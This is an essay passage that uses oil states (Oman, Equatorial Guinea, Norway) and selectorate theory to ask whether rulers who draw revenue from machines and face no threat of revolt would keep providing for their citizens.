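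Oil states provide some evidence of how rich rulers treat their subjects. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog made this comparison, which Drago and Laine quote, and it shows that an autocrat living on oil can provide very well for his subjects.

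Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, and otherwise tend to enrich a narrow circle. Drago and Laine add that a ruler who gave way under threat could later return to repression, and that AI surveillance and cheap drones might remove the threat altogether. Oman's improvement lasted four decades, so such concessions can be more durable than Drago and Laine suggest. But if fear of revolt sustained the improvement, Oman does not show what a ruler with nothing to fear would do.

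Norway did better than either country. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each resident. The state gets around 30 percent of its revenue from oil, so a government can depend heavily on such income without abandoning its citizens. In a study by Masi and Ricciuti that Drago and Laine cite, most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway and this study are the best evidence that existing institutions might hold, and they fit selectorate theory's prediction for large coalitions.

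Norway's example may not carry over fully to AI. Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil, as the economist Steinar Holden points out, and few countries have a similar history. Norwegians also kept their jobs, and the state still needed them as soldiers and officials. Drago and Laine argue that institutional reforms alone will not be stable, because the incentive to abandon people would already exist while governments were making the reforms.

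Norway's example applies to a country that still has its institutions when the money arrives. After a seizure of power, the new ruler has already broken or captured them. He may find the oil fund, the welfare ministry and the list of pensioners intact, and could keep paying benefits out of habit, conviction or a wish for popularity. If he needs no supporters, fears no revolt and collects his revenue from machines, he could also stop, and the theory doesn't predict which he will do.
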